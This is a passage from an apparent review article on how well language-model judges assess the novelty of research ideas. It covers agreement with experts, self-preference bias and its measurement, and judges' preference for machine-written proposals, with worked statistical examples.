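GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the experts' individual judgments, while two experts who had seen the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time. A judge that usually sides with the majority would be expected to have some advantage, because individual experts are often in the minority. Given how often these experts agreed, always siding with the majority would have matched between 72% and 78% of the judgments, so GPT-5.5 was close to the best possible result. It matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's 68% is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

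Participants in this test compared finished reports, not the novelty of ideas. An automated pipeline had produced the reports after refining each idea and running experiments on it. Artiles and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to compare undeveloped ideas by whether they were plausible but unlikely to occur to the research community, which is closer to novelty. The test on reports does not show that the model does this second task well.

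A separate survey allows a rough comparison between human raters and GPT-5.5. Ten people gave the system's ideas an average of 3.9 out of 5 for novelty and Claude Opus 4.7's ideas 3.8, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5's verdicts also showed only a modest difference at first, with the system's ideas winning 55.6% of their comparisons and Claude's 48.9%. When Artiles and colleagues kept the half of each group that had won most often and repeated the tournament, the figures were 72.2% and 27.8%. No human raters judged that selection, so the evidence for the larger gap comes only from GPT-5.5.

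In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) tested a judge of originality more directly. They trained a model to write research proposals and had GPT-5.1, from late 2025, compare each one with a reference proposal, which was a language model's reconstruction of a project that the US National Science Foundation had funded. They also gave GPT-5.1 the closest paper that a search had found for each proposal.

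Two experienced researchers judged 33 of these pairs. Kargupta and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 agreed with the researchers on originality 72.4% of the time, although the count they give, 43 out of 60, is 71.7%. The two researchers agreed with each other on 13 of the 15 pairs that both judged, or 86.7%. GPT-5.1 therefore matched a researcher's verdict less often than a second researcher did, though 15 pairs are too few to say by how much.

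Many of these comparisons may have been easy. In the full experiment, GPT-5.1 preferred the generated proposal to the reference in only 3% of cases when the small model Qwen3-8B had written it, 12% when GPT-4.1 had, and 56% when the specially trained model had. The human check mixed proposals from all three kinds of model. If it included equal numbers from each, and the researchers favoured the references as often as GPT-5.1 did, the two would agree about 64% of the time by chance. The overall agreement figure also doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 agreed with the researchers about the trained model's proposals, which matter most for the paper's claims.

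*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge with the five-point scale from RINoBench. Three doctoral students rated 20 ideas about language processing on the same scale. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.680 with the students' average when the question was how far an idea differed from the eight papers that had inspired it, and 0.504 when the comparison also covered related papers from a web search. With 20 ideas, the 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for the first correlation and near zero to about 0.8 for the second.

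In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had language models propose solutions to research problems, many of them biomedical, and used an LLM judge with access to relevant literature to score the solutions' novelty. They report that the judge's scores match experts' scores about as closely as experts' scores match each other. People also agreed with the judge about which method produced more novel solutions, preferring solutions based on analogies with other fields to those from the strongest rival method in 78% of comparisons.

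### Why the results differ

The age of the models is one obvious explanation. The large tests used models from 2024 and 2025, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna date from 2026. But the newer models also judged different ideas and were compared with different raters, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement is real. Running the newer models on RINoBench would be a much better test. Wang and colleagues used the same scale as Schopf and Färber, but they measured whether the judge ranked ideas as the students did, while Schopf and Färber measured whether it gave the right score. A judge that gives only 3s and 4s could do fairly well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

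The number of raters also affects the correlation. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with the average of three people, while Bao and colleagues compared theirs with one person at a time. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.36, the average of three has a reliability of 0.63, and a judge that correlates at 0.68 with that average would correlate at only 0.51 with a single rater. The difference in the number of raters would then explain some of the gap between the two studies, but not all of it.

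Differences in how widely the ideas range in novelty could explain the rest. Telling a very novel idea from a stale one is easier than ordering two middling ones, so a test that includes both extremes will produce higher correlations. If the same judge and raters moved to a set of ideas that varied only half as much in underlying novelty, and their errors stayed the same size, the judge's correlation with the average of three raters would fall from 0.68 to 0.35, and its correlation with a single rater would fall to 0.23. The same judge could therefore score well or poorly depending on which ideas it saw and how many people rated them.

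The solutions in the analogy study probably varied especially widely in originality. When asked how to predict protein folding, models that did not use the analogy method often proposed AlphaFold2, the best-known existing solution. The judge classed only 1.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions as novel when the model received a plain request, but 50.4% when it first drew an analogy with another field. A judge needs little expertise to recognise AlphaFold2 as old. The results also show that LLM judges can class many ideas as unoriginal, although RINoBench might suggest that they rarely do. They may do so more often when an unoriginal idea has a famous name than when it is a minor variation on earlier work.

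The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues had also written the papers behind the questions, and they found hypotheses like their own less novel. The judges saw only the question and its background, so they could not know what the scientists had already thought of. In the study by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the students and the judge read the same papers before giving their scores. That design tests whether a judge weighs given evidence as people do, but not the harder question of whether it knows the field.

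Researchers can also influence the results of these tests without being dishonest. A team that needs a judge can try several models and prompts and keep the one that agrees best with its annotators. In a sample of 20 or 33 items, the best of several mediocre judges can look good by luck. A team whose judge does badly will probably change it before publishing, so published results are likely to be better than average. The study by Artiles and colleagues also involves a commercial interest, since the company that funded it develops research tools and two of the paper's authors co-founded that company.

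Researchers can also have an incentive to report poor results for models. A new benchmark attracts more attention if current models fail it. Bao and colleagues had also trained their own judge, which looks better if other models do poorly. They give Deep Research's 43% for novelty in the main text, but the 61% from direct comparison only in a table at the end of the paper.

None of these tests combines a large set of ideas, several independent raters for each idea, and a team with no system to promote. A test with all three would be the most convincing. The small tests make it plausible that recent models can rank ideas that vary widely in novelty about as well as an individual expert can. They provide much less support for using a model's score as a cut-off or to separate ideas of similar novelty.

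### Replacing one judge with another

Results from testing one model may not apply to another. In an October 2026 test, four language models reviewed 200 published articles. The most lenient model recommended major revision or rejection for 35 of them (17.5%), while the harshest did so for all 200. These two models could have agreed on at most 35 articles, and the harshest model's recommendations gave no information about which articles were better.

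Neither rate is necessarily wrong. Journals often ask for major revisions to papers that they later publish, so a strict reviewer could reasonably recommend major revisions for most articles. The models might also rank the articles similarly and differ only in how strict they are. But anyone who uses the recommendations directly, for instance to discard weak submissions automatically, would get very different results from different models.

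The test concerned reviews of whole papers, which cover more than novelty, so it doesn't show how much the four models disagreed about novelty. NovBench provides some evidence on this by comparing the balance of positive, neutral and negative comments on novelty from models and reviewers. With the same plain prompt, GPT-4o's balance was fairly close to the reviewers' (0.70, where 1 is a perfect match), but that of GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, was much further from it (0.48). A developer who set a novelty threshold with one model would need to check it against experts again after an upgrade.

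## What is self-preference, and how can it be told apart from a correct verdict?

The choice of judge matters most when the judge also wrote some of the ideas. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants. A model that ranks its own ideas first may have this bias, or its ideas may be the best.

Self-preference is easy to confuse with broader biases. Suppose Claude Opus 5 judges four equally novel ideas: one of its own, one by Claude Sonnet 5, one by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by a human researcher. If it favours only its own idea, that is self-preference. If it favours Sonnet's idea as well, it prefers its model family, the related models that one developer trains. If it rates all three models' ideas above the researcher's, it prefers machine-written work. A developer can avoid self-preference by using a judge that wrote none of the ideas,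 and family preference by using a judge from a different family than the models that wrote them. Neither step removes a preference for machine-written work if all language models share it.

### The 2024 findings

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each choose between two news summaries, one of which the model had written itself. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the other one. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and his colleagues trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the versions that were better at it favoured their own summaries more. The team suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it, but acknowledged that a correlation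 can't prove this.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models. Some of it could arise without bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so many of the remaining pairs were probably close calls, which any judge would find harder.

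Wataoka and his colleagues proposed that self-preference comes from familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word of a text. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and by about the same amount whether or not the model had written it. A model might therefore favour its own text simply because that text has low perplexity. The researchers couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference.

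### When the judge is right

In an invented example, a judge compares its own text with someone else's in 200 pairs. It picks its own text in 130 pairs, while experts prefer the judge's text in 110.

| | Experts prefer the judge's text | Experts prefer the other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own text | 92 | 38 | 130 |
| Judge picks the other text | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

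Self-preference is legitimate in the 92 cases where the experts also prefer the judge's text, and illegitimate in the 38 where only the judge prefers it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure bias by subtracting the share of wins that a reference panel gives the judge's text from the share that the judge gives it. Here the result is 65% − 55%, or 10 points. It is also the difference between the judge's two kinds of mistake:

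net bias = undeserved wins − missed wins = 38/200 − 18/200 = 10 points

This measure can make an incompetent judge look biased. Chen and colleagues report a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, when it compared its own answers with those of a model 140 times its size. If a judge's own answers deserved to win 8% of the time, choosing by coin toss would give it a bias of 42 points, because it would pick them 50% of the time.

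Another approach is to look only at the 90 pairs in which the experts prefer the other text. The judge picks its own text in 38 of them, or 42%. A judge choosing at random would pick its own text in 50%, so this figure also needs a baseline. Suppose the judge makes the wrong choice in 36% of equally hard pairs in which neither text is its own. We would then expect about 32 of the 38 mistakes even without self-preference, which leaves only about 6 percentage points to attribute to it.

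Even those 6 points could be due to chance. With 90 pairs, the 42% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the 36% is uncertain too. Detecting a bias of this size reliably would take roughly 1,000 pairs of each kind.

### How much of the earlier evidence survives

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies lacked a control for errors unrelated to self-preference. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, find another model whose answer was also worse, and have the judge compare that model's answer with the reference. Because the judge wrote neither answer, its error rate serves as the control. They count as self-preference only how much more often the judge favours its own bad answers than other models' bad answers.

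They applied this correction to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons across nine datasets. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured with the earlier methods exceeded the control. Half of the individual results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The results varied widely between judges and tasks.

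| Judge and task | How often it favoured its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

The 10.4% figure makes the remaining bias seem smaller than it is. The starting figures are error rates, and random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so ordinary mistakes were bound to account for much of them. A remaining bias of 20 points could easily change which of two systems ranks higher, though the figure for Qwen2.5 72B is based on only 20 questions.

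The correction removes the evidence that GPT-4 favours its own summaries. GPT-4 was less likely to prefer the worse of two summaries when it had written that summary itself than when another model had. Roytburg and colleagues didn't repeat the training experiments, so the link between a model recognising its own text and preferring it remains an open question.

Their control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. Restricting the control to answers with the same mistake, or to models of similar ability, gave similar but less precise results. On subjective tasks, language models also decided which answer was better, so the verdicts treated as correct were uncertain.

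### Tests with objective criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge answers yes or no to each item on a list, such as whether a response avoids commas or whether a piece of code passes a particular test. Pombal and his co-authors looked at the items that each output had failed and calculated

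self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On tests of following instructions, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. The bias was clearer on coding problems, where GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct, but it was far more likely to overlook a failure in its own code than in other code.

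GPT-5's failures might have been subtler than those of weaker models, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard all 12 judges found them to assess. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. Difficulty seems to matter more for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, whose ratio was 6.0 overall but 1.1 in the hardest group.

A judge may also overlook its own errors because it still has the misunderstanding that caused them. If a model wrongly assumes that a function returns a sorted list, it may write faulty code and later judge the code correct for the same reason. Similarly, a model with no knowledge of an earlier paper might propose the paper's main idea and then judge it to be new. The user would get an inflated verdict even though the model had no preference for its own work.

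Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective, such as whether the tone is appropriate. After adjusting for how leniently each judge scored overall, GPT-5 gave itself almost 5 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B almost 11. But Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overlook its own failures than other models' failures. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five models, so these figures are less certain than those for code.

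### Comparing judges on the same text

Researchers can look for self-preference without an answer key by giving several models the same text to judge and checking whether the model that wrote it rates it higher than the others do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

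These results show that a simple count of wins can be a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked that answer near the top, only 0.97 places lower than Claude did. Qwen3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons, yet ranked it 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

Ranks also limit how much self-preference can be measured, because no answer can rank above first. The win rate for Claude Opus 5 implies that the other judges gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0, so it could rank them only about one place higher than they did. Its gap of 0.97 is therefore close to the maximum and does not show that it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol. Ansari and colleagues also had no completed physician review, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven could have been right.

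*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to measure judges' preference for their own model family. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from all four. Qwen judges supported their own family's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, and for Yi judges the difference was about zero. But judges in general favored Qwen's answers most and Yi's least. The paper therefore also compared how much each family's answers were supported by that family's judges and by other judges. This difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

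Other studies find that the bias often disappears or reverses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 31 points more often than a baseline drawn from pairs of other models' answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 23 points less often. Even with this baseline, a judge that likes long answers and also writes them would appear to favour itself. Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove such general tastes, but they may count either answer in a baseline pair, so on average it reflects only how consistently a judge chooses.

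*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. All ten then rated every selection without knowing which model had made it. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher on a seven-point scale, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly.

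Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. For originality, the judges rated their own selections 0.13 points lower, though this result did not hold up in a more cautious analysis. Individual judges still differed considerably, so the near-zero average doesn't mean each judge was neutral.

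### Familiar wording or a sense of authorship?

The contrast between full answers and story selections suggests that self-preference depends at least partly on wording. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in their own family's text as in other families' text. Controlling for this difference reduced their estimate of family preference by 61%. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, because some other feature of the text could make a judge find it both predictable and good.

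Pombal and colleagues found evidence that familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. Even among the quarter of coding outputs that judges found most predictable, judges were 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own work. The results fit better with the earlier idea about recognition. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified its own output as its own and 0.72 when it did not. However, some distinctive feature of the code might have affected both the identification and the verdict.

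Telling a judge who wrote something can bias its scores. Chae and colleagues attached the words "your own selection" or "another language model" to selections that the judge had already scored about equally. Selections with the first label scored 0.43 points higher, whether or not the label was true. On research proposals, that label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale. Ansari and colleagues, however, found that showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge may connect a product name with itself less readily than the words "your own".

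### Reducing the bias

Hiding authorship removes the effect of labels, but a judge may still prefer familiar wording. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge saw them. With an "attractive" style, the measured bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This also suggests that wording contributes to the bias, though some of what was measured could still be poor judgement rather than self-preference.

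In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They worked out how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B differed between biased and unbiased choices about news summaries, then added a correction while the model was judging. Three of their four corrections reversed 97% of the cases where the model had unjustifiably chosen its own summary, while a prompt reminding it about self-preference reversed none.

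The corrections also reversed many choices that had been right. Even the least damaging of the three reversed 47% of the judge's legitimate choices of its own summary and 50% of its correct choices of the other one. In the invented example, the judge made 56 mistakes in 200 pairs. At these reversal rates it would make at least 70, because nearly all of the 38 undeserved wins would disappear but about 69 correct verdicts would become wrong. Barzdukas and colleagues also trained the judge on examples of all these kinds of choice. This training reversed only 49% of the illegitimate choices, but at most 11% of either kind of correct choice. In the example, mistakes would fall to 52 or fewer.

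Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then took the majority verdict. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5%. The original procedure scored each answer on its own, so the improvement may come partly from the switch to direct comparison.

A panel of judges dilutes the bias of any one member. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a majority vote of five models from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to 4. Across many possible panels, the members' accuracy mattered more than the number of model families. Panels cannot remove errors that their members share, and the five models sometimes passed the same faulty code.

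### Why novelty is the hard case

Novelty can't be checked automatically the way code can be checked with tests. Researchers usually rely on experts' verdicts instead, but these are too noisy to reliably separate legitimate from illegitimate self-preference.

Suppose a perfect judge of novelty compares its own ideas with 200 reference ideas, and its own are truly more novel in 120 pairs. An expert who is right about 70% of pairs, which is realistic for a single reviewer, would prefer the reference idea in 92 pairs and be wrong about 36 of them. The judge correctly picks its own idea in those 36, so it appears to have an illegitimate self-preference rate of 39% (36 of 92).

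The control that Roytburg and colleagues propose doesn't solve this problem if the models that write the ideas differ in ability. Suppose another model's ideas are truly more novel than the references in only 80 of 200 pairs. The same expert will prefer the reference in 108 pairs and be wrong about 24 of them, so the perfect judge will appear to err in 22% of those 108 pairs. Subtracting that from 39% leaves 17 points that would be counted as self-preference, even though the judge has none. More experts per idea would reduce the problem, but at considerable cost.

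Comparing judges on the same ideas avoids the need for a correct verdict on each pair. In a crossed design, several models and several human researchers write ideas on the same topics. The same models, along with human experts, then score every idea without knowing who wrote it. Each average score has four parts:

score = overall average + judge's generosity + quality of the author's ideas + this judge's extra liking for this author

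Self-preference belongs in the last part. These invented averages on a ten-point novelty scale show how to find it.

| Judge | Model A's ideas | Model B's ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Model B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Human experts | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose experts rate model A's ideas half a point above model B's. If A rates its own ideas a full point above B's, and B rates both sets equally, then each model favours its own ideas by half a point relative to the experts. Without the expert ratings, A would look biased and B would look fair.

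The table also shows a preference for machine-written work. Model A rates B's ideas half a point above the human ideas, while the experts rate the two equally. Model B rates A's ideas a full point above the human ideas, while the experts rate them half a point above. Each model therefore favors the other's ideas over the human ideas by half a point more than the experts do. To separate self-preference from preference for a model family, the study would also need at least two models from each family.

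The experts can disagree about individual ideas without spoiling the result, because the design uses their average over many ideas. Differences in quality between ideas also cancel out, since every judge scores the same ones. Biases the experts share would not cancel out. If experts undervalued machine-written ideas, for example, fair judges would seem to favour those ideas.

A further condition could separate the effect of an idea from the effect of its wording. Each model would rewrite the others' ideas, so that some of Model A's ideas appeared in Model B's prose and some of B's in A's. If Model A favoured whatever it had written up, regardless of which model produced the idea, the cause would be style. If it favoured its own ideas in any wording, the cause might be a shared gap in knowledge or a consistent view of what counts as novel. The design could not show whether that view was mistaken.

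Chae and colleagues had ten models write research proposals. Another model rewrote the proposals in a common style, and the ten models then scored all the proposals on novelty and other criteria. This covers much of the crossed design, but the study had no human authors or judges, so it can't show whether the models prefer machine-written work.

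## Do judges favour research ideas written by language models?

A model that does not favour its own ideas may still favour machine-written ideas in general. Higher scores for generated ideas do not prove this, since the human experts in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues also rated such ideas as more novel than human-written ones. Comparisons of the same ideas by both models and experts are better evidence, but there are few of them. Sternlicht and colleagues point out that the large tests of novelty judges have used human-written ideas, and that earlier work on generated ideas was small and covered few topics.

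### Experts and judges compare research questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* introduces RQ-Bench, a benchmark of research questions rather than full proposals. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria chose questions because a judge can assess their novelty without also having to assess a method. They started with about 200,000 computer science papers from January 2025 to April 2026 and kept only highly cited ones published in a journal or at a conference. For each of the final 746 papers, language models identified the earlier work that had influenced it most, the gaps in that work and the paper's own contributions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote down the questions each paper had addressed, producing 1,434 in total. Human checkers compared 50 of these questions with the papers and accepted all of them.

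Six models read the same earlier work, but not the paper, and proposed five questions each. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. The judges scored each question alone, and also scored the paper's question side by side with a model's five. A model won if its best question scored higher than the paper's.

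GPT-5.5 did best. When the judges saw one question at a time, its best question beat the authors' question on non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases with Gemini as the judge and 43.3% with DeepSeek. Most of the other cases were ties. When the judges compared the two questions side by side, these figures rose to 79.3% and 53.3%. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that direct comparison amplifies the judges' preference for generated questions. With DeepSeek as the judge, however, GPT-5.5's win rate on originality fell from 56.7% to 51.4%.

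Two experts then compared 50 pairs of questions for non-obviousness without knowing their source. Each pair contained the authors' question and the best of GPT-5.5's five.

| | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 (78%) | 7 (14%) | 4 (8%) |
| Expert 2 | 28 (56%) | 19 (38%) | 3 (6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 (8%) | 41 (82%) | 5 (10%) |
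| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 9 (18%) | 26 (52%) | 15 (30%) |

In one pair, the background paper was about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. GPT-5.5 asked what changes AlphaZero would need to play well under a particular shogi rule. The authors asked how to use AlphaZero's kind of search to train language models to reason. Both experts preferred the authors' question, but both judges preferred GPT-5.5's.

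The experts often disagreed with each other too. They gave the same verdict on 60% of pairs, compared with about 49% expected by chance (kappa 0.21). The second expert preferred the authors' questions 28 to 19, which could be due to chance, but the first expert's preference for them could not. Agreement between an expert and a judge ranged from 22% to 40%, and kappa was never above 0.06. The judges leaned the opposite way from the experts overall, but beyond that, their verdicts were almost no help in predicting which question an expert would prefer in a particular pair.

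### What the expert verdicts can settle

Self-preference probably does not explain the judges' choices. Gemini gave GPT-5.5's best questions an average of 1.98 for non-obviousness and its own best questions 1.81. DeepSeek also rated GPT-5.5 above Gemini, but by a smaller margin (2.18 to 2.08). If Gemini favoured its own questions, its margin should have been smaller than DeepSeek's.

Gemini had reconstructed the researchers' questions from the papers, so these questions were also in Gemini's wording. A preference for familiar wording could therefore have favoured them, at least when Gemini was the judge. RQ-Bench compares topics that researchers chose with topics that models proposed, but all the prose is machine-written, so a general preference for such prose cannot easily explain why the judges preferred one side.

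The expert comparison does not control for Gemini's wording, because the experts read the same text as the judges. Gemini also had access to each paper's answer, and some of the reconstructed questions include part of it. One is how a reward model that scores each step could improve reasoning in a technique for generating text faster. The experts may have found such questions less obvious because of this hint, or recognised the well-known papers behind them.

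A more serious problem with the judges' win rates is that each model had five chances to beat a single question. If a judge had no preference among the six questions and never gave ties, one of the model's five would come first in 5/6 of cases, or 83%. Scores from 0 to 3 produce many ties, which lower this figure. The last column of the table shows the win rate expected if the six questions were interchangeable and the share of ties stayed the same. This rate is a range because it depends on how many questions share first place in each tie.

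| Judge | Source of the five questions | Wins on non-obviousness | Ties | Wins if all six were interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | GPT-5.5 | 79.3% | 12.4% | 73–77% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51–61% |
| Gemini | Gemini | 69.7% | 18.6% | 68–74% |

The judges' results are therefore close to what we would expect from judges with no preference for generated questions. This calculation may overcorrect, because a model's five questions probably resemble each other. If they were nearly identical, having five chances would hardly help, and a win rate of 79% would indicate a real preference.

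The experts saw only one question from each side, so the advantage of having five chances did not affect their verdicts in the same way. Both experts mostly thought that GPT-5.5's winning questions were not less obvious than the authors'. But this does not show that the judges favoured generated questions because a model had proposed them.

A weak judge with no bias could produce the same reversal. Suppose generated questions are on average one standard deviation less novel than the authors' questions, and the judge's scores correlate with underlying novelty at only 0.35. The highest-scoring of five generated questions would often be one the judge overrates. If scores follow a bell curve, the judge would place the highest-scoring generated question above the authors' question about 75% of the time. A perfect expert comparing the same two questions would prefer the authors' about 67% of the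 time.

Comparing the authors' question with one randomly chosen generated question would be a fairer test of bias. The best-of-five result still matters because automated research systems also generate many ideas and keep the ones a judge rates highest. They are therefore likely to keep some ideas mainly because the judge overrates them.

### Narrow questions

The experts said many of the generated questions were narrow and too close to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the two judges score how far each question depended on a background paper's own method, data or results, from 0 for a broad question to 3 for one confined to that paper. The authors' questions averaged 0.47. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.17, even though only the broadest of its five questions counted. Because GPT-5.5 did worse despite this advantage, the finding is stronger than the one about novelty.

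The models' instructions probably caused some of the narrowness. The prompt required specific questions based on gaps in the supplied papers and prohibited themes from outside them, whereas the human researchers had no such restrictions. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed the restrictive instructions, the dependence score of Gemini's questions, with Gemini as the judge, fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same score as the human researchers' questions.

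Gemini's average originality score for its own questions also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90, the same as the average for the authors' questions. In side-by-side comparisons with the authors' question, the broader questions won on non-obviousness in 52% of cases and tied in 22%. If the six questions had been interchangeable, with the same share of ties, the broader ones would have won in at least 65% of cases. Gemini therefore seems to have ranked the authors' question above a typical broad question of its own.

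A language model had written both the narrow and the broad questions, so authorship alone cannot explain why the judge's scores fell. The judge may have been rewarding specific detail. It was instructed to give full marks for originality to any framing that did not appear in the background papers. A question that names three number formats, two kinds of hardware and a particular measure of delay will almost always meet that standard, even if the experiment would be routine.

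After the change, the experts and judges disagreed less, but the experts still preferred the authors' questions, in 62% and 56% of 50 new pairs. Gemini chose the generated question in 50% of pairs and the authors' in 22%, while DeepSeek chose the generated question in 40% and the authors' in 38%.

Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that the experts' views on non-obviousness closely follow the judges' scores for narrowness. In the original 50 pairs, the first expert chose the question that Gemini considered broader 72% of the time. But this expert and Gemini each chose the authors' question in about four pairs out of five, so they would have agreed roughly 66% of the time by chance. The second expert agreed with Gemini only 46% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance. The two groups of questions do seem to differ in narrowness, but there is little evidence that narrowness predicts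 which individual questions experts will reject.

### The same projects, planned by people and models

RQ-Bench varied the topic and used machine-written prose throughout. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) instead compared human and machine-written proposals on the same topics. The study started with eight project ideas from researchers. For each idea, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher working on the topic wrote a one-page plan. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote a plan from the same title, background and goal, for 32 proposals in total.

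All the proposals followed the same template, and ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human-written ones with as few changes as possible. Four senior physicists and two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on clarity, choice of methods, resource planning and feasibility. They were not told who had written the proposals. Liu and colleagues later repeated the test with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

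| Reviewer | Average for machine-written proposals | Average for human proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.24 | 3.72 |

The AI reviewers scored the human proposals about the same as the physicists did, but scored the machine-written ones much higher. They did not favour their own developers' models. Both Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave ChatGPT's proposals the highest average score of the three models and Claude's the lowest.

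Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written each of the 32 proposals. The physicists were right about 79% of the machine-written proposals and 72% of the human ones. Guessing authorship probably did not cause the difference in scores, because the difference remained when an AI reviewer scored all the proposals before guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mistook a third of the machine-written proposals for human work but still scored the machine-written group half a point higher. A reviewer may prefer features that are common in machine-written text without recognising that a machine wrote it.

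The AI reviewers may have applied the scoring guide literally. The guide gave top marks for a logical sequence of phases and a precise list of data, software and computing needs, which language models readily supply. Machine-written and human proposals differed by about 1.2 points for clarity and for resources, but only 0.6 to 0.75 for methods and feasibility. The physicists used the same guide, but some noticed irrelevant methods and unrealistic timelines in proposals they took to be machine-written. A reviewer who does not recognise unsuitable tools can mistake a long list of them for thorough planning.

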